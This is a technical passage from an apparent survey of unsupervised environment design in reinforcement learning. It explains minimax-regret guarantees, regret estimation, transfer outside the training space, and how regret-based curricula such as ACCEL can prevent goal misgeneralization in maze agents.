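If Θ contains only the first two levels, minimax regret selects A, because A scores 0.2 less than B on level 1, while B scores 0.3 less than A on level 2. Adding level 3 reverses the choice, since A scores 0 there and B scores 0.9. If a designer leaves out level 3, perhaps to save memory, the trained student will satisfy the guarantee but score 0 on that level, and no measurement on levels 1 and 2 would reveal the failure.

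Letting the student choose between A and B at random reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. On the first two levels, the student's best mixture is to choose A 60% of the time, which gives a worst-case regret of 0.12. With all three levels, the best mixture is to choose A only 25% of the time, and the worst-case regret is 0.225.

A student that could recognize each level would have zero regret on all of them, because it could play A on level 2 and B on the others. The trade-off exists only because the available policies can't do this.

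### When training falls short of the theorems

Dennis and colleagues caution that training several agents together may not converge, and the car-racing runs of Mediratta and colleagues did not. The antagonist stayed ahead of the protagonist even on simple tracks, whereas at any equilibrium the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level.

Reaching the lowest possible worst-case regret can also stop the student from learning. Suppose two mazes look identical until the student commits to a turn, and the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. A correct guess earns 0.9 and a wrong one earns 0.5. The student can do no better than guess at random, which earns 0.7 on average and gives a regret of 0.2 in both mazes. A regret-maximizing teacher can keep proposing these two mazes forever and never propose a maze where the student's regret is 0.15, even if the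 student can see everything in that maze and could still improve.

In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) found that learning did stagnate early in this way. They proposed a stricter rule for choosing among the minimax regret policies, and an algorithm based on it, ReMiDi, which kept learning in their experiments.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such cases weaken the guarantee. If the student can observe the whole level and its policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average return is within ε of the best possible for any mixture of levels in Θ. If it sees only part of the level, the shortfall can grow by the unavoidable regret on the worst mixture of levels minus the unavoidable regret on the mixture it meets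 in use. In the example, a student that meets only fully visible mazes could fall short by an extra 0.2. PAIRED's and ACCEL's maze students see only a small area around themselves, so the weaker guarantee applies to them.

The theorems also assume that the teacher has access to the true regret, which in practice it has to estimate. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) adds that high-regret levels may not be good for learning anyway. For tasks where the student either succeeds or fails, it describes an alternative score called learnability, which is p(1 − p), where p is now the student's success rate. On a solvable level with a reward of 1 for success, true regret is 1 − p.

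| Success rate | True regret | Learnability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

A teacher that maximizes learnability never chooses levels that the student always fails, even though regret is highest on those levels. This may well be sensible, since a student can't learn much from levels it never solves. In *No Regrets*, the learnability method slightly outperformed the others on 10,000 sampled solvable levels, though every method solved the vast majority of them. But there is no theorem about the student's worst regret under this method.

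The usual regret estimates have a similar flaw, since positive value loss is zero on a solvable level that the student has never solved. Jiang and colleagues call this estimate highly biased because it depends on what the current policy achieves rather than what the best policy could. According to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), the common scores avoid unsolvable levels only by favouring levels with high success rates. The paper proposes a score that can identify harder levels, but it may also rate an unsolvable level highly if the student's network overestimates the return on that level.

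*TRACED* (2025) instead adds a correction to positive value loss, based on errors in predicting how the environment will change. It proves that

|true regret − positive value loss| ≤ C₀ + L · M

where M measures the prediction errors, L combines two constants, and C₀ collects the remaining error. Adding L · M to the score removes the second term from the bound. C₀ remains, however, and a developer would rarely know the right value of L.

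So with an estimated score, even a perfect equilibrium guarantees only that the worst estimate is low.

### Results outside the parameter space

None of these theorems predicts how a student will perform on a level outside Θ. Experiments have found both good performance and complete failure.

Parker-Holder and colleagues trained ACCEL students on 15 × 15 mazes, then tested them on 51 × 51 mazes without further training. The larger mazes allowed more than 5,000 steps, compared with 250 in training.

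| Method | Success on 51 × 51 mazes | Success on 101 × 101 mazes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACCEL | 53% | 8% |
| PLR | 25% | 4% |

No setting of the training parameters produces a maze of either size. Successful students roughly followed the left-hand rule, keeping a wall on their left until the goal appeared. The rule requires only a local view and works in a maze of any size if all the walls connect, so a student can learn it in a small maze and use it in a large one.

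The drop at 101 × 101 may come from accumulating small errors. These mazes have about 3.9 times the area of the 51 × 51 ones. If the risk of a fatal mistake grows with area, a success rate of 53% should fall to 0.53^3.9, or about 8%, which matches ACCEL's result. But the same calculation gives less than 1% for PLR, so the match may be a coincidence.

Students transferred to new obstacles on the walking task, but not very reliably. After training on the five-parameter terrain, which has no stairs, ACCEL's students solved 12% of stair courses, compared with 2% for PLR's and 1% for ALP-GMM's. The same ACCEL students solved 12% of the terrains that met all three of POET's difficulty conditions, which are inside the parameter space. Some of these terrains may be impossible for the walker, so the success rate doesn't measure regret directly. But it shows that including a kind of level in Θ doesn't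 ensure that the student can solve levels of that kind.

PAIRED's best-known transfer results come from two human-designed mazes, Labyrinth and Maze. PAIRED's students solved 40% of trials on Labyrinth and 18% on Maze, while students trained with domain randomization solved none. These results come from only 50 trials per maze, ten for each of five training runs. The ACCEL paper uses a later retraining of PAIRED for comparison, which solved 45% on Labyrinth but only 2% on Maze.

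The Labyrinth and Maze tests may fall outside PAIRED's parameter space, depending on how many blocks they use, but Dennis and colleagues don't give the numbers. They say that the Empty and 50 Blocks tests fall outside the training range, but they don't classify Labyrinth or Maze.

Suppose a maze fills the 13 × 13 area with corridors and walls one tile wide, and has exactly one route between any two places. It has 7 × 7 = 49 open cells joined by 48 openings, for a total of 97 open tiles. The other 72 tiles are wall, which exceeds PAIRED's limit of 50 blocks. Getting down to 50 blocks would mean opening at least 22 more gaps, each of which creates a loop. If Labyrinth and Maze are traditional mazes with few loops, PAIRED's adversary cannot build them at all. This seems likely, but confirming it would require their actual block counts.

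The hand-written XLand tasks of Stooke and colleagues mix new combinations of familiar parts with features from outside the training space. Their goals still use XLand's predicates, so the final agent's score on them is mostly evidence that it could handle new combinations. The test world with a chasm, where the agents got stuck, is a clearer case of leaving the space.

Students can apply general skills, such as following a wall, well beyond the levels they trained on, so a designer can't rely on a small Θ to limit what a student can do. A large Θ also doesn't guarantee that the student can do every task in it.

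### Goals that the training levels can't tell apart

A student can also carry its skills into new levels and use them for the wrong purpose. Suppose we train a mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is always in the top-left corner. The mouse may learn to go to the corner instead. Both goals lead to the same behaviour in training, but if the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse may run skilfully to an empty corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, and they call the unintended goal a proxy.

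Abdel Sadek and colleagues study when training can prevent a student from learning a proxy goal instead of the true one. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy does worse on the true goal than the best policy, by more than an amount C. On the other levels, pursuing the proxy doesn't reduce performance on the true goal. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in later use.

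The first theorem is about training for the highest average return. It assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α is no more than ε, one such policy pursues the proxy perfectly and, in later use, falls short of the best return by more than βC. For example, let α and ε both be 1%, β be 100% and C be 0.9. The policy that pursues the proxy then falls short by at most 0.01 on average in training, but by more than 0.9 in later use. The theorem shows only that training could produce this policy.

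They prove in their second theorem that if the student observes the whole level, a policy within ε of minimax regret will have an expected return at most ε below the best possible when deployed on any mixture of levels in Θ. The bound holds because a regret-maximizing teacher would respond to a student that ignored the cheese by proposing levels with the cheese away from the corner until the student stopped ignoring it.

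The experiments used three kinds of 13 × 13 maze:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the proxy is to reach the top-left corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the proxy is to reach a dish, which usually has the cheese on it.
- In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns reward for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. The proxy is to collect keys for their own sake. Most training mazes have three keys and ten chests, while the distinguishing ones have ten keys and three chests.

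The experiments compared domain randomization with robust PLR and ACCEL, varying α from 0.001% to 10% and also trying 0% and 100%. Each regret-based method ran with two estimates of regret, one based on the best return so far on the level and the other on an exact calculation of the best possible return. For Keys and Chests, the exact calculation checked 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect things.

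Domain randomization learned the true goal only when about 10% of training levels were distinguishing in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. With fewer, its students still navigated well but pursued the proxy. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method learned the true goal with 1% distinguishing levels. ACCEL with exact regret did best and was robust in all three mazes at every positive share, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000.

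The choice of regret estimate mattered a great deal in Keys and Chests. ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it estimated regret from the best return so far. A student rarely gets a high return by chance in a maze with only three chests, so this estimate was too low on the levels that the student needed. Even the better methods produced some students that did well overall but failed at particular cheese positions when the researchers tested 122 positions in one maze.

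When α was zero, the main version of ACCEL failed too. Its edits could move walls and the mouse but not the cheese, so every level in its store still had the cheese in the corner. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese anywhere, ACCEL found levels that separated the two goals by itself, and the student learned the true goal. The task space was the same in both cases, but the original edits could not reach those levels.

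If Θ contains no distinguishing levels, no teacher can find one. On the toy grid, suppose the designer fixes the goal in the bottom-right corner. This leaves 29 levels, and a student that learns to go to that corner has zero regret on all of them. Now suppose the goal can also be in the top-right corner, two moves from the start. A student that goes down the left side to its usual corner and stays there gets a return of 0, while the best return is 0.90. Even one such level gives the teacher a task on which this student has positive regret.

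Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this condition explicitly. They assume that the student can train on distinguishing levels once the teacher finds them, and that the reward is correct on those levels. They don't assume that anyone knows the proxy in advance. They also expect more capable teachers to get better at finding rare distinguishing levels.

A designer who doesn't know the proxy can't easily check whether Θ separates it from the true goal. But the designer can look for features that accompany the goal in every level, because each of them could become a proxy. In PAIRED's mazes, for example, the goal is always a green square, so no maze in that space can separate "reach the goal" from "reach the green square", however capable the teacher is.
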